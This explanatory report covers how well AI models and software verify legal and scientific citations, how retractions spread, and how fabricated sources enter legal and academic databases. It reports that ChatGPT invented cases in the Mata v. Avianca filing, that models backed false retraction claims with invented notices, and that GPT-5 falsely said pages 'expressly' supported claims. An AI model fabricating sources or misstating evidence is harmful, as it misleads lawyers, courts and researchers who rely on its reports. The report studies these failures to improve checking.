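Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite to test how well software checks both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. Of its 1,300 entries, 1,000 are excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 entries are older language models' statements of what a case had decided, only 42 of which were correct. The researchers scored the models being tested on 390 entries and let them search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of each kind of error that three of these models caught.

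| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name and citation do not match | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors overall, compared with 58.2% when it could not search. But only 40.8% of its flags were right, even though the test contains far more errors than ordinary briefs do. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model run in Anthropic's agent software, Claude Code, caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right.

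Many false flags came from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, for example by finding a later opinion that cited the same case.

Missing page numbers also make it harder to check the cited page. The official page numbers of American opinions come from commercial publishers, and free copies often omit them. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. In an earlier blog post, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 detected only 18.2% of wrong page citations, compared with 82.8% of all errors. They attributed the low rate to lack of access, not to the model's ability, and want free public access to the official versions of opinions. Canada comes closer to this with CanLII,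 a free database that covers every Canadian jurisdiction but does not allow automated agents to use it.

Access would solve only part of the problem, because models miss citations to the wrong page even when they have the text. *Is this Citation on Point?* gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page if it was on the right topic. In a small sample, legal analysts disagreed with the intended answers 12% to 16% of the time, so a few of these misses may be defensible.

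GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13% of the genuine citations. When it was instructed to check that the page supported the claim and contained any quoted words, it caught 73% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine citations.

A false-positive rate of 13% would make an existence check useless, but it does less harm when checking whether a source supports a claim, because misreported sources are much more common than invented ones. Suppose a checker catches 60% of bad citations and wrongly flags 13% of good ones. About one flag in 80 will be right at Zhao and colleagues' base rate for invented references, compared with two in seven at 8%, the rate of major citation errors in medical papers. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for legal briefs.

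Models are better at spotting claims that a source contradicts than claims it doesn't address. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent decisions by New York's highest court, along with 3,396 short claims about them. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those for which it contained no evidence. They had the most trouble with claims that brought in a relevant precedent the court had never mentioned. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. However, a model wrote the claims, apparently Gemini 3 Flash itself, which may have helped its score.

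These studies test how well general-purpose models check citations. The hallucination rates of 17% to 33% that law librarians still quote come from Magesh and colleagues' *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which instead tested the answers of commercial legal research tools. That paper first circulated in 2024, so the products it tested are now old, and the newer studies do not show whether they have improved. Harvey's test of AI-written briefs, which Hicks describes, is closer to what lawyers do with such tools. It found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, a mistake that comparing the brief with its sources would not reveal.

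### Tests on scientific papers

CiteVerify is a citation-checking program from FirstPrinciples, an AI research organisation. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe running it on 46 physics reports written by the organisation's own AI system. In reports from the second of two versions of that system, CiteVerify judged 4,611 claim-citation pairs and found 86 contradictions. There were also subtler failures. Some reports said a numerical limit was missing from the literature when the cited paper contained it, and some used a background reference as evidence for a prediction. A language model gave all these verdicts, and Sadeghi and Khajavi do not compare them with human judgements, so the results don't show how accurate CiteVerify is.

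*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, does measure accuracy. The system first compares each claim with the cited paper's abstract, which was enough for 67% of claims, and fetches the full paper only for the rest. It scored 86.7 out of 100 on a test set called SCitance, 4.5 points more than the best model that read only abstracts. The test portion has only 91 claims, and GPT-3.5 made the contradicted ones by negating real sentences. Mocan and colleagues think these obvious negations inflate scores on this set.

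Real errors are harder to judge. Given the relevant passages, GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 91% of claims in SciFact, a set with clear contradictions written by people. It was right on 72% in the biomedical set, where many of the errors are oversimplifications or weak support, and on 66% in a third set, which Liu, Zhou and Labbe annotated by hand in *SciCiteVal*. All three figures count "partly supported" as supported.

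In the test on eight complete manuscripts, Mocan and colleagues' program agreed with a human annotator on 71% of verdicts. In most disagreements, the program's verdict was "partly supported" and the annotator's was "supported". Only one person judged these manuscripts, and nearly all their citations were sound, so the test is weak evidence of how many bad citations the program would catch. In normal use it takes about 11 minutes per manuscript, so it is a practical way to find passages for a reviewer to read.

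### When one model checks another

A language model checking a false claim may accept it for the same reason another model wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Taking a vote among several models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

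A standard formula shows how much less. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine models were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Adding more models doesn't get round this, because the formula can never exceed 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.39, even a hundred models would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

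The models' errors also overlapped in the New York test. If the seven models had made errors independently at the same rates, three or more would have been wrong together on about 50 of the 3,396 claims. They were wrong together on 290. Demir and Canbaz suggest that a majority vote could reduce the errors, but a majority could not have been right on the 158 claims (4.7%) that at least four models misjudged. Gemini 3 Flash alone did better, with about 3% wrong.

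Some of these shared errors may be faults in the test. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, and the claim said the case was about leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. Many models accepted this description. Demir and Canbaz agree that it is legally accurate but count accepting it as an error because the decision never uses those words. Many lawyers would probably accept it too.

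Models also differ in the kinds of errors they make. When Sadeghi and colleagues gave models only abstracts, GPT-5.4 classified 33% of the supported claims as having too little evidence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 34% of the claims that did have too little. A model that errs on the side of caution is a good choice for the first stage of a check, because the claims it flags are then checked against the full text.

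Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement is a better answer to the objection. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, GPT-5 accepted some citations to the wrong page. When those citations included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, and an exact search would have flagged them. Exact search also makes mistakes, for instance when a scan is poor, but there is no reason to expect the same mistakes a language model makes.

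Exact matching can also test the checker's reasons. In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, its reasons included a false claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something. If the model must quote the supporting passage, a program can check that the passage is in the source and reject the verdict if it isn't. A person can then read a few sentences instead of a whole opinion.

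A genuine passage can still be the wrong evidence, because it may come from a dissent or repeat an argument that the court goes on to reject. Demir and Canbaz tested models on the first problem, using claims that attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse. The models correctly classified 86% of these claims as false on average, compared with 96% of claims that simply reversed the outcome. The stored record should therefore include enough of the surrounding text to show who is speaking.

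Someone also has to decide which of a model's approvals to examine. When a panel of models judges claims without seeing any source, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the panel's riskiest approvals to be checked against evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing a panel on a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes its members share.

A stored passage is most useful when the verdict is "supported" or "contradicted". If the checker finds that the source doesn't address the point, there is no passage to store. The checker can record which text it searched and whether that text was complete, but anyone who doubts the verdict has to read the source again.

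## Telling those who relied on a source that it has fallen

A claim can match its source word for word and still be unsafe to repeat if a journal has since retracted the source. A retraction is a notice that withdraws a published paper, usually because readers can no longer rely on its findings. It is science's closest equivalent to overruling a case. To learn of a retraction, a reader needs an index that links a paper to later notices about it, as a citator links a case to later decisions that cite it.

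### Garfield's borrowing from Shepard's

In *Citation Indexes for Science*, the American information scientist Eugene Garfield (1955) proposed a citation index for research papers, modelled on Shepard's. He wanted scientists to see criticism of earlier papers so that they would not unknowingly cite fraudulent, incomplete or obsolete data. He thought a careful scientist would check a paper as lawyers checked a case, provided it was quick. He argued that the index would be worth compiling for this purpose alone.

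Garfield planned to number every journal and article. For each reference in an article, a clerk would fill in a card with the numbers of the citing and cited articles and a letter for the type of citing document (O for an original article, R for a review, A for an abstract). Sorting the cards by cited article would produce the index.

The cards had no letter to show how a citing paper treated the one it cited. A scientist could learn that a review had cited a paper, but not whether the review had praised it or called it a fraud. The likely reason is cost. Garfield estimated that scientists published between one and three million new articles a year, while Shepard's covered about 30,000 cases. He pointed out that relatively unskilled workers could do most of the coding, but they could not have judged what one biochemist thought of another's results.

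He also compiled a sample entry for Hans Selye's 1946 paper on how the body adapts to stress. Of more than 500 later articles in the same journal, 23 cited it. Several listed it among their references but never mentioned it in the text. In an index that records only which articles cite which, these look the same as articles that build on Selye's results.

The Science Citation Index, which Garfield's company began publishing in the 1960s, kept the citation links but left out the treatment labels, so it resembled the Shepard's of 1875 more than the Shepard's of its own day. Researchers and administrators came to use it largely to count citations, a use Garfield had also suggested in 1955 when he wrote of an article's "impact factor".

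### From the journal to the reader

News of a retraction starts with the journal, and journals are often slow to retract. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, studied 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found a median of 21.3 months between publication and retraction. It is unclear how much of that time passed after the editors knew of the problem, because journals don't usually disclose when they found out (文, 2026, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a Chinese news report).

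In November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies proposed that editors assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish a notice or be settling the outcome within 12, and resolve most cases within 25, according to the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*. The committee's report came out five days late because some of its references gave the wrong first names for authors. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report on Maintaining the Reliability* (2026) explains that staff had added references after the citation check and nobody had repeated it.

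After editors decide to retract a paper, other people have to pass the news on. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a voluntary standard from an American standards body, says the publisher should put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title (the colon shows that the word is a label and not part of the title), watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice in both directions, and make the notice free to read. The publisher should also send a machine-readable record to the services that index the paper.

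The first of those services is usually Crossref, where most journals register their DOIs. If the publisher sends no update, the paper still looks sound in Crossref's record. NISO also lists bad practices, such as giving the notice the same DOI as the paper, or deleting the paper's record instead of correcting it.

Retraction Watch, a news site founded in 2010, compiles its own database of retractions rather than relying on publishers to announce them. Crossref bought the database in September 2023 and opened it to everyone, so anyone who runs a search engine or a journal can now download a good list of retracted papers. The database held 55,237 entries in August 2024 (Baas, 2025, *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*) and about 72,000 in September 2026, of which 66,764 were retractions.

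PubMed marks retracted articles and links to the retraction notice, but many services still omit this information. OpenAIRE, a large EU-supported research index, has no field for retraction, although Crossref supplies the data. *Retraction without Traction* (Stade and Williams) reports that a retraction appears there, at best, as a word in the title. In *Identification of retracted publications and completeness of retraction notices in public health*, Bakker and colleagues (2024) looked up 441 retracted papers in 11 databases and similar services. Fewer than half of the 2,841 records they found showed that the paper was retracted. Fewer than 5% of the papers were marked as retracted in every service that held a record of them.

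That study used records from before the NISO standard could have had much effect, and nobody seems to have measured how many publishers and databases follow the standard now. The standard covers retractions, removals and expressions of concern (editors' warnings of a possible problem), but not ordinary corrections.

Authors who have already saved a paper can learn of its retraction through Zotero, a free reference manager that has checked its users' libraries against the Retraction Watch database since 2019 and warns them of a match. A PDF saved in a folder gets no such warning. A copy downloaded before the retraction has no retraction watermark, and Tay observes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that hardly anyone clicks the small "Check for Updates" badge that many publishers print on the first page.

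The last step, telling readers of the papers that cite the retracted one, is the weakest. NISO suggests that the publisher inform those responsible for works that rely heavily on the retracted paper, "if feasible". Its example is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. But a publisher can't easily tell which of several hundred citing papers rely on the retracted one, because a citation index lists them all the same way.

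### Citations that come after the notice

Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched Retraction Watch's list of retractions to OpenCitations, an open index of citations, and found 979,533 citations to retracted papers. Of those with a usable date, 323,756 (33.4%) came after the retraction.

Some of these authors had no chance to know about the notice. A tenth of the late citations appeared within 76 days of it, when the citing papers were probably already finished. But nearly two-thirds of the late citations (207,410) appeared more than a year after the notice, and most journals take less than a year to publish a submission.

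The share of citations counted as late depends heavily on how a study divides "before" from "after". Thornhill tried five rules, all used in published studies, and the share ranged from 18.7% to 45.0%. The Retraction Watch list can also inflate the count, because it includes corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. Including papers that no journal ever retracted would have raised the count of late citations by 35.7%. One such paper, which described an early laboratory test for Covid-19, would have added 6,379 by itself. Eleven of the earlier studies that Thornhill reviewed used the list, and none stated whether these entries had been filtered out.

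Citing a paper after its retraction may also be proper. The most famous retracted paper, Andrew Wakefield's 1998 article linking a childhood vaccine to autism, has been cited 1,519 times since its retraction in 2010, presumably often as a scandal. Finding out how common this is requires reading the sentences around the citations. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, did this for open-access biomedical articles in PubMed Central. Of the 13,252 passages they found that cited a paper after its retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, reports that such studies usually find about 5%.

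*Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (Schneider and colleagues, 2020) traces citations of a 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids for patients with lung disease, which the journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Of 112 later papers whose text the researchers could examine, 107 cited the trial without mentioning the retraction, and 44 of those described it in detail. The researchers then read a sample of 152 papers that in turn cited these papers, and found misinformation from the original trial in 23. Checking those 23 papers' reference lists for retractions could easily have missed the problem, since the lists need not include the trial.

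### What happens when the retracted trials come out

Passing mentions of a retracted trial do little damage, but a meta-analysis uses the trial's data in its calculations. Anyone with the data can remove the trial and see what changes. Xu and colleagues searched for every systematic review that had pooled any of 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses. After sixty student volunteers extracted the data, the researchers tried to reproduce each published result. They succeeded for 3,902 of the meta-analyses, which they then recalculated without the retracted trials.

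| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The effect changed in size by more than half | 15.7% |

So about four in five kept both their direction and their significance. Meta-analyses of only a few trials were more fragile. The 3.9% is harder to interpret because, when every trial in a meta-analysis was retracted, the researchers counted the result as a change from some evidence to none. There were 205 such cases among the original 4,095 meta-analyses, and only 218 meta-analyses in the "both" group, so these cases may account for much of that group.

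Those 218 meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and the researchers found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from the reviews. These documents did not necessarily give bad advice. For example, one review pooled 19 trials comparing two anti-nausea drugs and found a clear difference between them. After the retractions, only three trials remained and the difference disappeared. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery had cited the review but did not use that result.

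In a more borderline case, a review of two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, found no clear difference in the number of dominant follicles (the ones likely to release an egg). Removing one retracted trial left a small but clear difference. A 2019 Canadian guideline that cites the review advises against offering letrozole's class of drugs to couples with unexplained infertility, on the grounds that they have no benefit over clomiphene. The advice may still be right, since a difference in follicles may not mean a difference in births, but someone ought to re-examine it.

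Xu and colleagues also write that a single retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average. That average covers only the 312 trials that appeared in at least one review in their set, and excludes the three-quarters of retracted trials that appeared in none.

Checking the trials for retractions while writing the reviews would have prevented only some of the damage. In 38.3% of the reviews, at least one trial had already been retracted when the review came out, so the reviewers could have found the notice. In the rest, the retraction came later. The French research group CRESS found a similar pattern in 50 reviews from leading medical journals, 74% of which came out before the retraction. Removing the retracted studies changed the statistical significance of 18 of the 166 meta-analyses that the group recalculated, GPnotebook reports. When a retraction comes after the review, the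 only remedy is to notify the review's authors and readers.

### What a citator for science would have to record

Suppose that a 2016 paper, A, reports two findings about a new painkiller. It lowers pain by 12 points on a 100-point scale, and the tablets keep for two years at room temperature. In 2024 the journal retracts the paper because someone had invented the pain scores. A separate laboratory did the storage tests, and nobody doubts them. Five later documents are involved:

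| Document | How it uses A | Effect of the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| B, a meta-analysis | Pools A's pain scores with three other trials | Needs recalculating |
| C, a new trial | Took its dose from A, then collected its own data | Results stand, but the reason for the dose does not |
| D, a survey article | Lists A among twenty recent trials | Merely mentions A, so nothing rests on it |
| E, a pharmacy handbook | Repeats the storage advice | The advice still has support |
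| F, a clinical guideline | Recommends the drug because of B and never cites A | Depends on what happens to B |

B can be recalculated without A. A found a reduction of 12 points, and the other three trials found reductions of 3, 2 and 1 points. A had twice the weight of each of the others because it was more precise (a standard error of 1.5 points, against about 2.1). The pooled estimate was (2 × 12 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 5 = 6.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 7.9. Without A it is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2.0 points, with an interval of −0.4 to 4.4. The remaining trials do not show that the drug works, so F no longer has grounds for recommending it.

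An ordinary citation index lists B, C, D and E under A without distinguishing them, and omits F. Legal citators have the same gap, because they don't flag a case when a decision it relies on is overturned. A scientific citator would need to record, for each link, which of A's findings the later document uses and whether any of its conclusions depends on that finding. It could then send B's authors an urgent message, C's authors a routine one, and F's authors a message if B's result changes. Authors could record both facts when they write the paper. Otherwise a person or a model has to infer them from the text.

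Stade and Williams suggest using an existing algorithm, PageTrust, to spread doubt from a retracted paper through the citation network instead of messaging each author. If the links are unlabelled, this would presumably cast some undeserved doubt on D and E. It would also lower B's score, when B needs a new calculation.

The reason for a retraction also matters. Stade and Williams note that a paper retracted for lack of ethics approval may still report valid findings, unlike one retracted for fabricated data. In the trial study, about a quarter of the recalculated meta-analyses contained trials retracted for reasons other than their data, and removing those trials shifted the results about as often as removing the others. In such cases the recalculated result is not necessarily better. NISO recommends that notices give the reason for a retraction but sets no standard list of reasons. It also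 warns that publishers sometimes can't legally disclose a finding of misconduct, so a notice that doesn't mention fraud is not evidence that there was none.

Most unreliable findings never lead to a retraction. *Beyond retractions*, a commentary on the trial study, describes retractions as "the tip of a much larger iceberg". Suppose A had been honest work with a lucky result, and a trial of 900 patients later found a reduction of one point. No journal would retract A for that. A citator would have to record the failed replication next to the pain finding and leave the storage finding alone. It would need similar entries for contradictory results and corrections, each with the date, the passage and the name of whoever assigned the label. Even corrections are hard to find in one place today, and the Retraction Watch list has only 1,509.

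### How near scite comes

The nearest existing product is scite, a commercial citation index. Its software uses the sentences around a citation to label it as supporting the cited paper, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it, and users can see both the label and the sentences. This restores some of what Garfield left out, but the label applies to the citation as a whole, so readers have to work out from the text which finding the later authors disputed. A "supporting" label also doesn't mean that the later paper depends on the earlier one, since two independent experiments can support each other.

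An independent test suggests that scite's labels miss most supporting and contrasting citations. Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite*, started with 324 citations of retracted papers in systematic reviews, of which only 98 had a label in scite. The researchers judged 42 of these 98 to be supporting, 17 contrasting and 39 mentioning. Scite had labelled two as supporting and the other 96 as mentioning. Its labels matched the researchers' on 41 of the 98, and would have matched on 39 if it had labelled every citation as mentioning.

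This was a small sample of one unusual type of citation, and scite may have improved its software since. Using the "contrasting" label cautiously also has an advantage, because a wrong label could damage a sound paper's reputation. But a scientist who used scite to look for criticism of those retracted papers would have missed all 17 disputes.

### A science without a supreme court

Better software would not remove the deeper objection that a label such as "contradicted" could make a live dispute look closed. A legal citator only has to report what a higher court has settled. No scientific body can settle a question that way; a journal can withdraw its own paper, but it can't rule on whether a drug works. In the example, both trials could be right if the 900 patients had back pain and A's patients had migraine.

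One option is to record events and leave verdicts to the reader. "A 2020 trial of 900 patients with back pain found a reduction of one point" remains true however later disputes are settled. Legal citators already do something similar when they note that courts are in conflict. This is only partly convincing, because busy readers want a signal they can take in at a glance, and lawyers have shown how easily people read a coloured flag instead of the entry behind it. A scientific citator could reserve its flags for formal notices, such as retractions and expressions of concern, and list replications and disputes without a colour. Even these flags can be wrong. Retraction Watch has 160 entries for papers that a journal replaced under the original DOI, and a service that doesn't account for this will mark the replacement as retracted.

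A flag also affects people's reputations. The National Academies want journals to keep judgments about a paper's reliability separate from any inquiry into misconduct, so that researchers can correct honest mistakes without disgrace. A citator that used the same red symbol for honest mistakes and misconduct would work against this.

It is safer to have a language model report what later authors wrote about a paper, and quote the passage, than to have it assign the labels by reading the paper itself. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors of method. The models flagged between 58% and nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. In a hand check of 30 articles, some of the claimed errors were wrong, others were trivial,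 and only two looked plausible. Stronger models are now available, but labels like these would mark most of the literature as flawed.

### Do AI research tools notice retractions?

Many researchers now first encounter a paper through an AI tool's summary, so the tool needs to detect when a paper has been retracted. Models without web access rarely do. Thelwall asked the same three models about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The models identified between 12% and 18% of the retractions. All three missed the same 125 papers, so a vote among them would not have helped. They rarely called a paper retracted when it was not, doing so in 55 of about 49,000 answers, but they often supported the false claim with a detailed retraction notice that no journal had issued.

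Tools that can search have done better, but not well. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight papers and Claude for seven. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers, did so for none. Depending on the tool, the topic overview included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

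*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. By its count, ChatGPT-4o based its answer on retracted work 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times and DeepSeek once. DeepSeek's low count may reflect difficulty identifying which paper a question was about rather than caution, because ChatGPT-4o was the best of the three at identifying the papers.

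Stade and Williams blame the data that the tools receive, not the models. Tay's experiments partly support this. The tool Undermind warned about a retracted paper when its records included "RETRACTED" in the title, and missed another when they did not. But scite's AI assistant summarised a paper without a warning even though scite's own index marked it as retracted. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across the page, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM all summarised it without comment. The tools that searched the open web caught the retraction, apparently because Retraction Watch had written about it.

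All of these products have changed since, and no comparable test of the tools in use at the end of 2026 seems to exist. People still trust them. In Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall remarks that a conscientious author might paste a whole reference list into a chatbot to save time.

For directly cited papers, Tay recommends that developers download the Retraction Watch data, look up the DOI of every paper a tool retrieves or a user uploads, and have an ordinary program add the warning so that the model can't omit it. In the painkiller example, this would catch A every time. It wouldn't flag the meta-analysis that pooled A's invented scores or the guideline that relied on it, because no journal has retracted either.

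## Keeping fabrications out of the registers

A program that checks whether a source exists by looking up its DOI or case number is reliable only if every source in the register is real. But legal databases copy what judges publish, Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists, and preprint servers accept papers from strangers. A fabrication can enter a register by any of these routes, and a program that relies on that register will then report it as genuine.

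### An invented opinion in Westlaw and Lexis

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers responded with a filing that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals decision about whether a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for such claims. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the filing, had searched for *Varghese* and not found it, but assumed that ChatGPT had a source he lacked.

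Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed what looked like excerpts from the invented cases. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) called the legal analysis in one of them, "Varghese", gibberish. The excerpt begins with a claim over a death and turns into a complaint by a man who could not board an overbooked flight. It used another case's docket number and quoted earlier decisions that did not exist.

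On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also attached the fake opinion, "Varghese", to his order, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the opinion's full text along with the order and turned its citations, which were to other invented cases, into live links. Within a few days both services had replaced the text with an image of the pages and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what the lawyers had filed, but the image had no links or copyable text.

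By June 2026 other courts had cited the *Mata* decision 289 times by Shepard's count and 265 times by KeyCite's. Only one, a federal appeals court, had cited "Varghese", and it did so while disciplining a lawyer and describing the danger of invented cases. So no court seems to have mistaken "Varghese" for law since Castel published it.

This is weak evidence that the image and the disclaimer worked. "Varghese" is a famous fake and comes with a long explanation of why it is fake, so judges might have avoided it anyway. The citators also count only citations in court decisions, so they would miss one in a lawyer's brief that nobody noticed. Tracking an obscure fake in a little-read order would test the labels better, but nobody seems to have done that.

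### Warning labels and missing links

Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top of such decisions, usually within a day or two of adding them. The note explains that the document discusses unverified citations, that a party or its lawyer probably got them from an AI tool, and that Westlaw has kept them in the text without links. When UNC Law Library described the practice in June 2026, Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a dedicated Shepard's signal, a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. Lexis also planned to let users jump to the first suspected fake and see what was wrong with it, such as an invented case or an invented quotation from a real one.

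Leaving out the links matters because an invented citation often has the volume and page number of a real case. ChatGPT placed "Varghese" at volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter, a page that belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*. An automatic link would take the reader to that decision and make the citation look real. Both services have occasionally made this mistake.

The labels miss some decisions, especially from state courts. These are the American totals in early June 2026:

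| List | Federal decisions | State decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis, with a warning | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw, with a warning | 645 | 152 |

If the lists overlap as much as possible, Lexis had labelled about 93% of the federal decisions in Charlotin's database and 64% of the state decisions, while Westlaw had labelled about 90% of the federal decisions and 45% of the state ones. Some of the unlabelled state decisions may not need a label because they may not be in the commercial databases.

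The notices are also hard for software to use. The librarian who wrote the UNC post had set up an alert for Westlaw's warning, and did not discover that Westlaw had changed the wording until the alert stopped working. A fixed code in each record would still work after the wording changed. Westlaw has since added a topic number for the use of AI by lawyers, but it does not mark individual citations as fake.

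### When the judge's own opinion is wrong

The court itself introduced errors in a ruling by Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, unlike the fake citations that Westlaw's note describes as "not attributable to the Court." The ruling, issued on 30 June 2025, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) printed part of a letter in which the company's lawyer listed the errors. The opinion misstated the outcomes of three cited cases, in which the judges had granted the motions to dismiss, not denied them. It also contained numerous quotations that were not in the cited decisions.

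Some of the fabrications concerned the facts of the lawsuit. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists two statements that the opinion attributed to the defendants, though nobody had alleged they made them. In one, the chief executive supposedly said that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Checking whether the cited cases existed would have caught little of this, since most of them were real.

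Before Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited it to keep their own case alive, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* in Today's General Counsel. Outlook's lawyers answered that the decision contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", and the shareholders withdrew their reliance on it. CorMedix's lawyer mentioned in the letter that the errors had already come up in the Outlook case, so the attempt to rely on the opinion may have given someone a strong enough reason to check it.

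In a letter answering a senator's questions about AI, Neals later attributed the opinion's release to "human error" and wrote that its withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm to the parties. The errors do not seem to have spread to a second ruling. But for three weeks the opinion was a genuine decision of a federal court, and any register would have confirmed it as one. *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion* (Konnath, 2025) reports that Neals filed a corrected version on 19 August.

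Deleting a bad ruling can leave the court record incomplete. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a Mississippi judge, replaced an order that relied on statements from four people whose declarations were not in the record. Fox News reports that the state's lawyers then asked him to put the original back on the docket so that the appeals court would have a complete record. A register therefore needs to keep a false document available as evidence while making sure that nobody mistakes it for authority, which the image of "Varghese" does fairly well.

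### Entries made from other people's references

Scientific registers differ in what they require before creating an entry. Crossref's record of an article comes from a publisher's deposit. A search engine may require much less. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that a citation index collects papers, extracts their references, matches them to works it already has and counts the matches. Indexes differ in how they treat references that match nothing.

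When papers cite a fabricated work, Google Scholar can create an entry for it, marked "CITATION", from the details those papers give. The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it accumulates citations like any other. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another free index of research, appear to show only references that match a work they hold. The commercial indexes Scopus and Web of Science let users search unmatched references, but only through special features that few people use.

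Google Scholar's practice of creating entries for unmatched references has a legitimate purpose, since such a reference may be to a book that exists only in print or a report on a website. Tay's blog posts have such entries because scholars have cited them. An index that drops all unmatched references keeps out invented papers but also loses many genuine works.

Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of references that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them had risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some of these references are surely to genuine but obscure works, though such works would not explain a sudden rise. Zhao's method accepts any title that several papers have cited, so it will miss more fabrications as they spread.

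Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, found at least one reference they could not verify in 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly about AI in education. They warn that a researcher who searches for such a title may find an entry that seems to confirm it, even though the entry is based only on other papers that made the same mistake.

### Two papers that nobody wrote

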